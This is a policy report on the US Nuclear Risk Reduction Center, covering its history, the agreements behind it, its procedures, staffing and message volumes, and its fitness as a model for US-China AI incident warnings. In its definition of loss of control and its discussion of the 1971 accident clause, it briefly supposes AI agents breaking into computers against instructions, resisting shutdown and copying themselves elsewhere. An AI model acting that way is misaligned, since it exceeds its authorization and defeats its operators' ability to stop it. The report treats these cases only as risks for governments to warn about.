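# The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a model for AI incident warnings between states

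## What the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center is and why it is proposed for AI

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC) is a round-the-clock office of the US State Department that exchanges formal messages with foreign governments about weapons, military activities and related security matters. Since 2021 its official name has been the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC). It opened in 1988 with a single line, to the Soviet Ministry of Defense. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, write that the center serves 13 treaties and agreements on nuclear, conventional, chemical and cyber matters and has more than 50 international partners besides Russia. Rose Gottemoeller is a former under secretary of state for arms control, and the paper argues for the center as well as describing it.

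Most of the traffic consists of notifications, which are messages in an agreed format that one government sends another because an agreement calls for them. A notification may announce a missile launch, an inspection or the restructuring of a military unit. The United States and Russia, for example, give each other at least 14 days' notice of a major strategic exercise with heavy bombers under one arrangement, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Such advance notice is a confidence-building measure, an agreed step meant to keep one state from misreading another's actions.

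Watch officers translate incoming notifications and pass them to the American agencies that need them. They also send American notifications to counterpart centers abroad, which answer them. Russia's center is part of its Ministry of Defense. The same link can carry ad hoc messages, which no agreement requires. On September 11, 2001, the United States used it to tell Moscow that the heightened American military alert was not directed at Russia.

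Much of the center's work does not involve nuclear weapons. In 2022 it received 2,405 notifications under two agreements on conventional forces in Europe, according to figures its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov. Russia sent 891 that year under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026.

The office is small. Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, found a handful of officers in a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department. In 2012 the center belonged to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, which the department has since renamed. The Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* describes a plan to combine that bureau with the bureau for nonproliferation. *H.R. 8086*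 (2026), a House bill that two members introduced in March, would give the center a statutory basis and have it report directly to the under secretary for arms control.

### The center and the hotline

The Washington–Moscow hotline is older than the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and serves a different purpose. The two governments agreed on it in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly diplomatic messages traveled. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) retells Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin's memory that the embassy in Washington handed its telegrams to a messenger and could only hope he went straight to the Western Union office. Leaders later used the hotline to try to calm crises, including the Six-Day War of 1967 and the crisis over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

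A hotline serves leaders or senior officials who have something urgent to settle. The center's officers only pass on information, in a form the governments negotiated in advance, so, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out, nobody higher up has to pick up a telephone each time. Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, two of the specialists who developed the idea, made the same distinction before the center existed, in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1986). They expected national leaders in a crisis to keep using diplomatic channels and the hotline, and thought it unwise to use the centers to resolve a dispute. The centers would add a way for technical specialists to exchange technical facts quickly.

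Proposals for AI often use the word "hotline" for either arrangement. The choice between them matters because a warning that an AI system has malfunctioned is primarily technical information, which a president is poorly placed to explain. How the other government should respond may well be a question for leaders.

### Origin in the war scare of 1983

The idea came from Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, who in 1982 proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow. A working group they organized set out a broad plan in 1983. The staff would watch day and night for events that could lead to a nuclear incident, exchange information about actions that the other side might misinterpret, and keep in close contact during an act of nuclear terrorism. They would also discuss nuclear doctrines, forces and activities. All exchanges would be voluntary. The Defense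 Department made more modest recommendations, including a facsimile link for the hotline.

Some supporters worried about faulty machines as well as suspicion between governments. The 1983 Stanford publication *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center* reports that William Perry, a former senior Pentagon official, supported a joint center. He drew on his experience of a false warning of a large-scale Soviet missile attack, caused by a computer malfunction at NORAD, the North American air defense command.

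More serious incidents followed in the autumn of 1983. On September 1, Soviet forses shot down a Korean Air Lines flight. On September 26, the Soviet early warning system falsely reported five missile launches from the United States, and one officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November, Soviet observers thought signals from Able Archer 83, a NATO nuclear exercise, meant that the United States might be ready to launch a real strike, and the Soviet Union raised its combat readiness.

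A notification line would have helped with Able Archer, because NATO knew it was an exercise and could have said so beforehand. The September false alarm arose inside Soviet equipment, so Washington had nothing to report. The line could have helped then only if Moscow had asked about the alarm and believed the answer.

In 1984 Nunn and Warner co-sponsored a Senate resolution urging President Reagan to negotiate. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to have experts study the idea, and their foreign ministers signed the agreement on September 15, 1987. The American center opened on March 22, 1988, and began formal operations on April 1. It sent its first treaty notification five days later and received the first Soviet one on June 2.

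### How the role narrowed

The center that opened in 1988 had a much narrower role than Nunn and Warner's working group had proposed. A presidential directive of February 1988, which the U.S. State Department quotes, defined the center as a "permanent, rapid, reliable, and private means" for transmitting notifications the two parties had agreed on. The directive did not assign it to conduct a dialogue on doctrine or organize a joint response to nuclear terrorism.

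Accounts differ on who cut the plan down. Several American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking it to reduce Congress's influence over the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite Blechman as one of these critics, for his April 1988 article "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They contrast this view with CIA reports on the talks from 1986 and 1987, declassified decades later. According to these reports, the American delegation suggested various roles for the centers, including notifications of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters.

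The CIA reports are good evidence that the American negotiators did not arrive with the smallest version already prepared. But the reports do not explain why the dialogue on nuclear doctrine was lost, since confining the centers to nuclear matters would not have excluded it. There must be another reason, and the critics' suspicion of the administration may still be part of it.

The loss also looks smaller in light of Blechman's earlier advice. Two years before, he and Krepon had advised that the centers begin with "clearinghouse" functions, meaning exchanges of data that reduce suspicion, and add joint planning for nuclear terrorism over time, but only the first stage happened.

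The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, gave the new office regular work. Washington had not decided where to house its center when the foreign ministers signed the agreement to create the centers. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Washington settled on the State Department only in late November, as it became clear that the centers would play a key part in the treaty. By the end of 1988 the two centers had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, nearly all of them under the INF Treaty. An AI channel may have to start without required messages like these, which would leave its staff little routine work to keep them in practice.

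The center's modest role proved easy to extend. In 1991 it joined the communications network of the European security conference that later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It took on notifications under the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and cyber notifications with Russia in 2013. The center was renamed in 2021 to reflect this growth, through National Security Presidential Memorandum 34, which the Federation of American Scientists lists under January of that year. This history is the most encouraging part of the record for anyone who wants to add AI, because the same office took on new subjects several times without a new founding agreement. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that neither the number of notifications nor the center's adaptability shows a reduction in risk.

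### Why AI incidents call for a warning

An AI incident is an event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior of an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. Loss of control is an AI incident in which a system acts outside its authorization and its operators cannot promptly stop or correct it. An example is a system that breaks into outside computers against its instructions and keeps going after its developer tries to shut it down. If thieves steal a powerful model and use it to attack a power grid, that is an AI incident but not necessarily loss of control, because the model may be doing what its new operators tell it to do.

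Published definitions differ in how much harm they require. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, add the condition that the event must endanger life or property in a way that requires "an urgent large-scale response". They leave out slow problems such as a gradual decline in a system's performance. Their condition would keep trivial faults off the line, but it would also exclude early warnings about events that are still small and that nobody yet understands, which might be the most useful warnings.

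Governments want a way to warn each other about AI incidents because these can cross borders and look hostile. In 2026 AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little human direction, accessed real systems without authorization. The affected government may see only that such an intrusion comes from another country, and it has to decide whether it faces an accident, a crime or the act of a state. In Ruhl's military example, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that whatever the weapon does is unintended. Both the American and Chinese governments have shown concern. Elmgren and Koh point to an American executive order on oversight of the most capable models, issued after the AI company Anthropic's limited release of its model Mythos. China's 2025 national emergency plan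 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi Jinping has spoken of "technological loss of control". In September 2026 the two countries agreed to establish a channel between them for AI incidents.

### Who has proposed the center as a model

Elmgren and Koh draw the most direct link between the center and AI. In 2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, they suggested that the State Department lead the American side of a notification channel, in part because it already runs the center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's technical contact point with frontier AI developers, would supply the expertise. In a note to their proposal, they imagine an "AI Risk Reduction Center" with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. This structure copies that of the existing center, which has a State Department official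 as director and a senior military officer as deputy.

Proponents find the model attractive because of shortcomings they see in the existing lines between the United States and China. The two countries have had a hotline since 1998 and a telephone link between their defense establishments since 2008. Calls on the defense link require 48 hours' notice, and neither line has specialists at hand who could judge what an AI incident means. An office that is always staffed and has forms ready in advance would avoid the delay, but it would still need the specialists.

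Gottemoeller and Zhukov also recommend the center for "other contexts and domains", but they work out a nuclear case, a network among the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Others who write about AI start from different precedents. Ruhl prefers the 1963 hotline and a 1971 agreement under which Washington and Moscow warn each other of nuclear weapons accidents. Elmgren himself moved to another model within months. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which he wrote with Godek in September 2026, recommends a standing dialogue informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Notification procedures remain in that plan as one of four functions, alongside shared definitions, routine exchanges of information and reviews after an incident.

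The center therefore has few advocates in the AI debate, and its long record is with Russia, whereas the current case involves China. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the five powers had not agreed by May 2026 to an American proposal to notify one another of missile launches. On November 19 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders, meeting in Shenzhen, promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which is still well short of a staffed line.

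Each part of the center has to be judged separately as a model for AI. Its officers follow a fixed procedure and mostly send messages because an agreement legally requires them to. The staff know arms control and several languages, which may not be enough to interpret a failing AI system. The threshold for a nuclear notification is usually plain, since a missile launch is either planned or not, but governments would have to agree on which AI incidents are serious enough to report. Armed forces know about their own exercises, whereas a private company may be the first to learn that its model has escaped its limits, and a government cannot pass on what the company has not told it. The center also needs a foreign counterpart with the authority and the will to answer at any hour, and enough credibility that the government receiving a warning acts on it, both of which depend partly on the other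 government.

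## The agreements that oblige a state to send a message

When an American watch officer tells Moscow about a planned missile test, the officer is fulfilling a written US commitment. The 1987 agreement that created the centers set up two offices and a link between them, but nearly all the duties to report come from other agreements, some older and some newer. An AI channel would likewise need a link and a separate rule about what each government must send over it.

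### What the 1987 agreement requires

The agreement has seven short articles and two protocols, printed in full in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Under Article 1, each government sets up and controls a center in its own capital, so there is no joint office. Article 4 lets each side staff its center as it sees fit, which allowed the Soviet Union to use its Defense Ministry while the United States chose the State Department. An AI agreement could include the same provision so that neither government would need the other's approval for its choice of ministry.

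Article 2 commits both sides to use the centers for the notifications listed in Protocol I, and lets them change the list by agreement. Article 3 provides for a dedicated facsimile line between the centers. Article 5 requires representatives of the two centers to meet at least once a year to discuss how the centers are working. Article 6 leaves the parties' obligations under other agreements unchanged. Under Article 7, the agreement took effect on signature and has no end date, but either government may leave after giving 12 months' written notice.

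The original list in Protocol I has only two entries, both for ballistic missile launches. One comes from a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents and covers planned launches toward the other country. The other comes from the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which requires warnings to ships and aircraft. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of launch notifications, that these public warnings mark out a danger zone three to five days ahead without disclosing that the reason is a missile. Both duties were more than a decade old in 1987, when the protocol provided a faster and more private way to send the notifications.

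Protocol I also allows each government, at its own discretion, to send other messages "as a display of good will and with a view to building confidence". The American message of September 11, 2001, which no agreement required, fits this clause. A government that receives a good-will message does not have to answer it.

All messages are confidential unless the parties agree otherwise. Confidentiality may make a government more willing to admit an embarrassing fault, which would be useful for AI incident warnings, but it also makes the system hard for outsiders to judge. Alberque and colleagues, for example, infer that Russia and the United States still exchange launch notices partly from the fact that neither has accused the other of stopping.

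Protocol II covers the equipment. The parties set up two satellite circuits, one on the Intelsat system and one on the Soviet Statsionar system, each able to carry 4,800 bits per second. They used facsimile machines of the same make and model, and encrypted the messages with random data from floppy disks. Each side wrote in its own language. Operators arranged transmissions over a separate text line. The United States supplied the equipment and the Soviet Union paid for its share. By 1995 the two sides were replacing the facsimile machines with scanned files, which they could do without changing the main agreement.

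### Where the duties come from

The table lists six of the agreements that require states to send notifications. Some are legally binding, and others are only politically binding, which means that a government has promised to comply but breaks no law if it doesn't.

| Instrument | What a state must report | When | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 (United States and Russia) | Nuclear accidents and unexplained incidents that could lead to nuclear war; unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, under the same condition; launches toward the other party | Incidents immediately, launches in advance | Legal |
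| Launch notification agreement, 1988 (United States and Russia) | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours ahead | Legal |
| New START, 2010 (United States and Russia) | Changes in the number, location and status of strategic weapons | Usually within five days of the change | Legal, until it expired in February 2026 |
| Vienna Document (OSCE states) | Armed forces and major equipment; exercises above a set size | Forces yearly, most large exercises at least 42 days ahead | Political |
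| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 (more than 140 states) | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | Before the launch, with no minimum period | Political |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Chemical weapons, their destruction, and certain industrial plants | A first declaration within 30 days of joining, then yearly | Legal |

The *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988) shows how little a useful notification has to reveal. A government gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so the submarine's position stays secret. The notice is valid for four days, and the government need not send another if the launch is delayed within that time or does not happen. An AI notification could similarly name the networks at risk without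 describing how the model works.

Binding duties seem to have held up better than political ones, though the comparison is imperfect. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the 1988 agreement since it took effect. Under the Hague Code, by contrast, Russia began sending launch notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining, among other things, that the United States was not complying. The United States started sending its own notices in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume.

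The 1988 agreement has only two parties, each of which wants the other's notices, whereas the Hague Code has to work among many states with different interests. But a legal duty does not guarantee compliance. India and Pakistan have also had a formal launch notification agreement since 2005, and each has complained that the other failed to report launches.

A state with no duty to notify others can change its practice from one launch to the next. China notified the United States before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. But it reportedly gave Washington little notice before it tested a submarine-launched missile on July 6, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

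### The 1971 duty to report a nuclear accident

The Accidents Measures Agreement contains the closest existing wording to a loss-of-control warning. Soviet and American delegations negotiated it alongside their first talks on limiting strategic weapons. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, one special working group dealt with the exchange of information after a nuclear incident, and another worked on improving the hotline. The United States proposed the duty to report incidents. The Soviet Union had been more interested in safeguards against unauthorized launches and in common action if a third country attacked.

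Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or "other unexplained incident" that involves the "possible detonation" of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon it is must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it.

The words "unexplained" and "possible" do a lot of work here. A government does not have to know what went wrong, or even whether a weapon has exploded, before it must send a warning. An AI agreement would need the same feature, because investigators may take weeks to establish why a system behaved as it did. Rewritten for AI, the clause might read:

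> Each government shall notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident involving possible loss of control of an AI system, if the incident could create a risk of armed conflict between them.

The first difficulty in applying these agreements to AI is defining the event that triggers the duty to notify. A nuclear explosion is a physical event involving a known object, and armed forces keep count of their warheads. Loss of control over an AI agent has no such clear beginning. An agent that exceeds its instructions may stop when an operator tells it to, or it may already have copied itself elsewhere, and the operator may not know which for some time. The word "unexplained" also narrows the duty much less for AI than for warheads, because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular result. A literal reading would cover a great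 many minor faults.

The condition about armed conflict would remove most of those faults but create new ones. In the nuclear case, a possible detonation is alarming enough that the condition excludes little. For AI, the government sending the warning would have to guess how the other side might interpret an intrusion, and a government that preferred to stay silent could always decide there was no risk of conflict. The condition would also exclude a runaway system that damaged hospitals in both countries if neither suspected an attack. Negotiators could cover that case by replacing "armed conflict" with "serious harm", but they would then have to define serious harm.

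It is also unclear which government should send the message. Every nuclear weapon covered by the 1971 agreement belongs to one of the two states, but a company in one country may have trained an AI model that a customer in another runs on computers in a third. The government where the developer is based may understand the model best, while the government where the computers are may be the only one able to switch them off. A workable clause would probably have to require both to send a warning, even though the other side might then receive the same warning twice.

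The promise to destroy the weapon works even less well for an AI system, because operators who have lost control of the system have no quick way to stop it. If it has spread to other computers, a government can honestly promise only to shut down the copies it can reach and report those it cannot.

An agreement that lists particular technologies may also fail to cover the one involved in an incident, as happened between India and Pakistan. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. The two countries' launch notification agreement does not cover cruise missiles. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and acknowledged the accident only 48 hours later, at a press conference. An AI agreement that covered only today's types of system could have a similar gap within a year or two.

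Articles 3 and 5 of the 1971 agreement may be better models for AI than Article 2. Article 3 requires a government that detects unidentified objects on its missile warning system, or signs of interference with that system, to report them if they could create a risk of nuclear war. This arguably covers the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, although reporting such an alarm also means admitting a weakness in one's own defenses. Under an AI version, the victim of an unexplained intrusion would contact the country the intrusion seemed to come from. The victim often knows first, and it would not need to establish who controls the AI system before sending a message.

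Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents, and lets either side inform the other or ask for information when it thinks this would help avert war. The other side has no duty to reply. The Vienna Document, by contrast, entitles a state that asks about unusual military activity to an answer within 48 hours. For AI, a right to ask with a deadline for the answer would be easier to negotiate than a complete list of reportable incidents, and it would still help a government that had just found foreign software in its power grid.

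Even for nuclear weapons, the message most like a loss-of-control warning goes primarily to leaders over the hotline, which also makes the center harder to cite as the precedent. Article 6 of the 1971 agreement makes the hotline the main route for urgent messages, and Protocol I in 1987 transferred only the launch notices to the centers. The State Department's account of later additions to the list does not include accident warnings, and it describes the centers as having no crisis management role. The good-will clause would let the centers send technical details alongside the hotline message. That division of labor looks sensible for AI too, with a brief alert going over the hotline and specialists sending the facts.

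### Legal routes for an AI agreement

The United States could send Russia an AI warning today under the good-will clause of the 1987 agreement. Only the American government would have to consent, and there would be no commitment to end later. But the message would have no agreed format, and its subject would be one that Russian officers had never discussed with their American counterparts. China is not a party to the agreement, so the United States cannot use the clause to warn China, the case that matters most at present.

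Washington and Moscow could instead add AI incidents to the list in Protocol I, or write a third protocol. Both governments would have to agree, but the 1987 text allows changes to the list, and they have used that provision repeatedly for new arms control agreements. The time needed would depend almost entirely on the AI wording.

Protocols I and II last as long as the main agreement and have no exit clause of their own. If an AI protocol followed the same pattern, a government that wanted to stop sending AI notifications would have to give 12 months' notice to end the whole agreement, including the nuclear link. This might discourage it from leaving, but a dispute about AI could then put a working nuclear channel at risk. The 1988 launch agreement avoids this problem because it is a separate agreement with its own 12-month exit clause and uses the centers only to deliver its notices.

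An executive agreement would work with China as well as with Russia. It binds the United States under international law, but the executive branch can make it without submitting it to the Senate (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The 1987 and 1988 agreements took effect on the day they were signed, which left no time for a Senate vote.

Negotiation can still be slow. The 1987 agreement took 22 months from the Geneva summit to signature, with two rounds of informal meetings and two of formal talks. The 1988 agreement took about two weeks. President Reagan said at the signing that the United States had proposed in mid-May to separate launch notices from the larger START treaty on strategic weapons. The two sides already had very similar language in the joint START draft. No comparable draft exists for AI, so 22 months is the more realistic guide unless governments begin with a very small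 agreement.

A signed agreement also achieves little if the parties leave the hard details for later. In June 2000 the United States and Russia signed a memorandum on a joint center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early warning data around the clock. Putting the memorandum into practice required a further agreement, but talks failed over missile defense, funding, liability and tax. The two governments eventually abandoned the joint center, which was harder to start than two national offices connected by a communications line.

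Congress would learn of an executive agreement even without voting on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to report such agreements and, since a 2022 amendment, some non-binding instruments. The department must publish the agreement's text within 120 days after it takes effect, according to *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*. The public could therefore read the rules for AI notifications, but not the notifications themselves.

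An executive agreement ends as its text provides. A 12-month notice period, like the one in the 1987 agreement, would stop a government from lawfully closing the line at the start of a crisis, though the government could still ignore the line. In the United States, Congress and the president have long disputed who may decide on withdrawal. *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan, 2018) traces that dispute.

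A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which can attach conditions. This gives the commitment broader political support, but including notification duties in a larger treaty can delay them or stop them from taking effect. The SALT II treaty of 1979 included notices of missile launches, which never took effect because President Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. START was ready for signature in 1991 but entered into force only in late 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). If the launch notices had stayed in START, they would have taken effect more than six years later than they did.

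Senate approval has not made treaties hard to leave. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, while the 1988 agreement on launch notices survived. Its modest content probably explains its survival better than its legal form does, since a launch notice places little burden on its sender and limits no weapons. An AI agreement confined to warnings would have the same advantage, but would lose it if negotiators added limits on training or inspections of laboratories. A treaty would then be the more natural form.

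A non-binding memorandum is the easiest document to obtain. The two countries' leaders can agree on it at a summit, and either can abandon it the next day without breaking international law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*, the text of the Constitution does not mention the president's authority to make such agreements, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. Congress can intervene by statute, as it did when it required a review of any nuclear agreement with Iran, binding or not.

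The choice of lead agency also affects oversight. The reporting duty does not apply to non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon could therefore sign a memorandum with the Chinese military without reporting it, though the State Department would have to report a similar one. The center's mandate could also be unclear. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would have it handle arms control "agreements or arrangements" but mentions only "agreements" for confidence-building. A memorandum on AI might fit neither description, though the under secretary could assign the work to the center as an additional duty.

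China's record suggests that it would prefer a memorandum to a binding agreement. Alberque and colleagues describe Beijing as preferring vague and voluntary measures with the United States, and it has resisted a formal launch notification agreement with Washington because it is concerned about operational security and intelligence gathering. But it signed one with Russia in 2009, so it does not object to all binding notifications. A short executive agreement modeled on the 1988 one would be better for AI, because it can take effect at once and ends only after a year's notice. If Beijing will accept only a memorandum, the two governments can still include a message format, a deadline for answering questions and a yearly meeting. They could later make those terms binding without restarting negotiations.

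## How a message is written, sent and read, and by whom

The United States and Russia still warn each other of missile tests. In August 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said it gives Washington launch notices on a mutual basis, according to the Russian state outlet RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Following one of these warnings shows most of what the center does.

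If the US Air Force plans to fire an unarmed intercontinental missile from California into the Pacific, the 1988 launch agreement requires the United States to notify Moscow at least 24 hours ahead. *NRRC Watch Center*, a State Department web page from about 2012, describes how the department's officers handle such a message. The equipment has changed since then, and some of the working methods may have too.

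### An American notice on its way to Moscow

The agency that has the information, rather than the center, drafts the notice and sends it to the center, usually electronically. For a missile test, that agency is presumably the Defense Department, which plans the launch. The drafter fills in an agreed format with standard wording, so nobody has to compose a diplomatic message from scratch.

The State Department's text of the 1988 agreement lets the sender mark the impact area by its corner coordinates or by a center point and radius. The sender also chooses the area's size, so the United States can warn Moscow without showing exactly where it is aiming.

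START required each side to add the missile's type and details of its telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts in flight, to its launch notices. These details included the radio frequencies it would use and whether it would encrypt the signal. The extra requirements lapsed in December 2009, as Alberque and colleagues recount, but the basic launch notice continued.

A watch officer at the center then proofreads the draft and checks that the agency has used the right format and that the notice complies with the treaty, which for a launch includes the 24-hour deadline. The officer follows written procedures, which the center's support staff keep current in consultation with other agencies. Other staff review the notice before it goes out.

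The officer checks the message's form, such as whether a set of coordinates is missing, but cannot tell whether the missile will land at the coordinates given. The officer also does not have to decide whether the test is important enough to report, because the 1988 agreement covers every launch of this type.

After clearance, the center sends the notice within a time window set by the drafting agency, the treaty or both. It always sends American notifications in English and leaves translation to the recipient. In Russia, the notice goes to the Ministry of Defense's Treaty Compliance Directorate, which serves as the counterpart center. Russian officials must then pass it to the people who watch for incoming missiles, and the United States has no control over that step.

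### A Russian notice on its way to American agencies

Russia's notice of a planned test reaches the center in Russian. Treaty rules require an officer qualified in Russian to be on duty at all times, and that officer translates the notice into English. The fixed format makes translation easier because the officer knows what each line should contain. It also allows software to translate some notices automatically.

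The officer then distributes the translation through the State Department's message system and networks that several agencies share. Officers handle messages in order of urgency. A report on the number of tanks in a military unit can usually wait. For urgent notices, the officer telephones the military and intelligence agencies, over a secure line when necessary, before preparing a written version.

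For Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the task is to pick up the message and pass it to the responsible agencies quickly. They suggest studying how long the center takes to translate and forward routine messages, but give no such figures themselves. Those times would be a better measure of its fitness for AI warnings than the number of messages it handles, since an AI incident could spread while a message waited to be translated. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that even a fast message reduces risk only if its recipients react sensibly.

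### The link

When Hammer visited in 2023, the lines to Russia ran over both satellites and undersea cables, and the center had two backup sites, so a broken cable or a fire at the State Department should not cut the connection. The department opened a modernized center on October 24, 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the two governments have since held technical talks on further modernization.

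Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages. The receiving government also needs authentication, which confirms that a message came from the other government. A dedicated link between two known offices helps to provide both, but neither guarantees that the contents are true. Moscow could send an authenticated notice of a missile launch with false coordinates for the landing area, and American officers would find out only when the missile landed somewhere else.

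Staff in Washington and Moscow test the line every two hours, with a person at each end. These tests should reveal a fault or an empty desk within about two hours, before anyone needs the line in an emergency. Hammer saw messages arrive on large monitors in a mix of Russian and uneven English. The two centers also exchange service messages about maintenance.

The center uses several kinds of connection for its other partners. In 1994 and 1995 it set up separate links with Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which had inherited nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union. By 2023 Ukraine had modernized its link, and Kazakhstan was negotiating an updated agreement. Most OSCE members share a network. The center also has a link to the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, and in 2010 it began sending its Hague Code notices by email.

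Email would be the cheapest choice for an AI channel too, and it may be good enough for routine papers. It would be poorly suited to a warning about an AI system that is breaking into computers, because the recipient could not be sure that the system had not tampered with the sender's email account. A separate line with its own equipment reduces that danger.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov want future links to be faster and more resilient. For their proposed network of five nuclear powers, they suggest briefings by outside experts and mention CATALINK, an Institute for Security and Technology project on crisis communications. They expect building a common technical platform for five countries to be complex. An AI channel between two governments could start with a simpler system, provided it did not depend entirely on networks that an incident might disrupt.

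### The people on watch

The watch runs in three eight-hour shifts every day of the year. The U.S. State Department staffs it with Foreign Service officers (career diplomats), civil servants and technical personnel. Watch officers handle the messages, and communications specialists operate the terminals.

The department does not appear to publish a headcount, and the only indication is Hammer's reference to a "handful" of officers on duty at any time. Staffing one desk around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, or about five allowing for leave and training. If a handful means four or five officers, the watch alone would need 20 to 25 people. At the same ratio, adding an AI specialist to every shift would require about five new posts.

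Some of the center's staff have duties besides notifications. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Officer*, a job notice for a post there, lists following political and military developments and advising on problems in arms control policy. The center's military deputy brings some military knowledge to a diplomatic office, which is useful because most of the messages concern armed forces.

The staff work in six languages, which the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* lists as English, Russian, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The list reflects the center's European history and does not include Chinese. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require at least one linguist on duty at all times who can translate both Mandarin and Russian and knows technical arms control matters. Enough people with all three skills to staff a permanent watch must be hard to find.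 The Congressional Research Service still listed the bill as a proposal in November 2026.

The center has also experimented with machine translation, in case it can no longer staff every language around the clock. Machine translation should work best for formatted notices, which use a small, familiar vocabulary. A free-text message about an AI system would be harder to translate, and a human translator would still have to check the result, because an error that turned "we cannot confirm that the system has stopped" into "the system has not stopped" could cause alarm.

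The State Department's reorganization has left the center's position slightly unclear. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary in charge, told a Senate committee that the department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in July 2025. The center presumably moved with the arms control bureau to the new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, but DiNanno did not mention it. The reorganization plan also called for a 15 percent cut in the department's US-based staff, according to the Arms Control Association. It is not publicly known whether the watch lost any posts.

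A different bureau, the new Bureau of Emerging Threats, leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security, though DiNanno oversees both. An AI warning would therefore arrive outside the bureau whose diplomats are responsible for the subject. The House bill might make this easier to manage by requiring a protocol, with liaison roles, for coordinating the center's work with other agencies.

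### How many messages the center handles

The center's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov yearly figures for 2017 to 2022. The totals below combine incoming and outgoing messages and leave out cyber notifications.

| Agreement | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New START | 2,207 | 2,420 | 2,368 | 2,120 | 1,704 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document | 1,643 | 1,784 | 1,918 | 1,124 | 1,276 | 1,597 |
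| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1,191 | 1,158 | 1,024 | 957 | 925 | 899 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 1,001 | 647 | 1,004 | 578 | – | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 132 | 131 | 171 | 118 | 113 | 199 |
| Hague Code of Conduct | 46 | 48 | 44 | 131 | 132 | 180 |
| Two treaties on underground nuclear explosions | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| INF Treaty | 12 | 6 | 2 | – | – | – |
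| Service and miscellaneous messages | 10 | 27 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 6,258 | 6,237 | 6,560 | 5,056 | 4,168 | 4,976 |

The 2022 total averages about 14 messages a day, or fewer than five per shift. The workload probably varies from day to day, because some agreements call for yearly reports. Launch notices under the 1988 agreement have no separate row, so the center may have counted them under New START.

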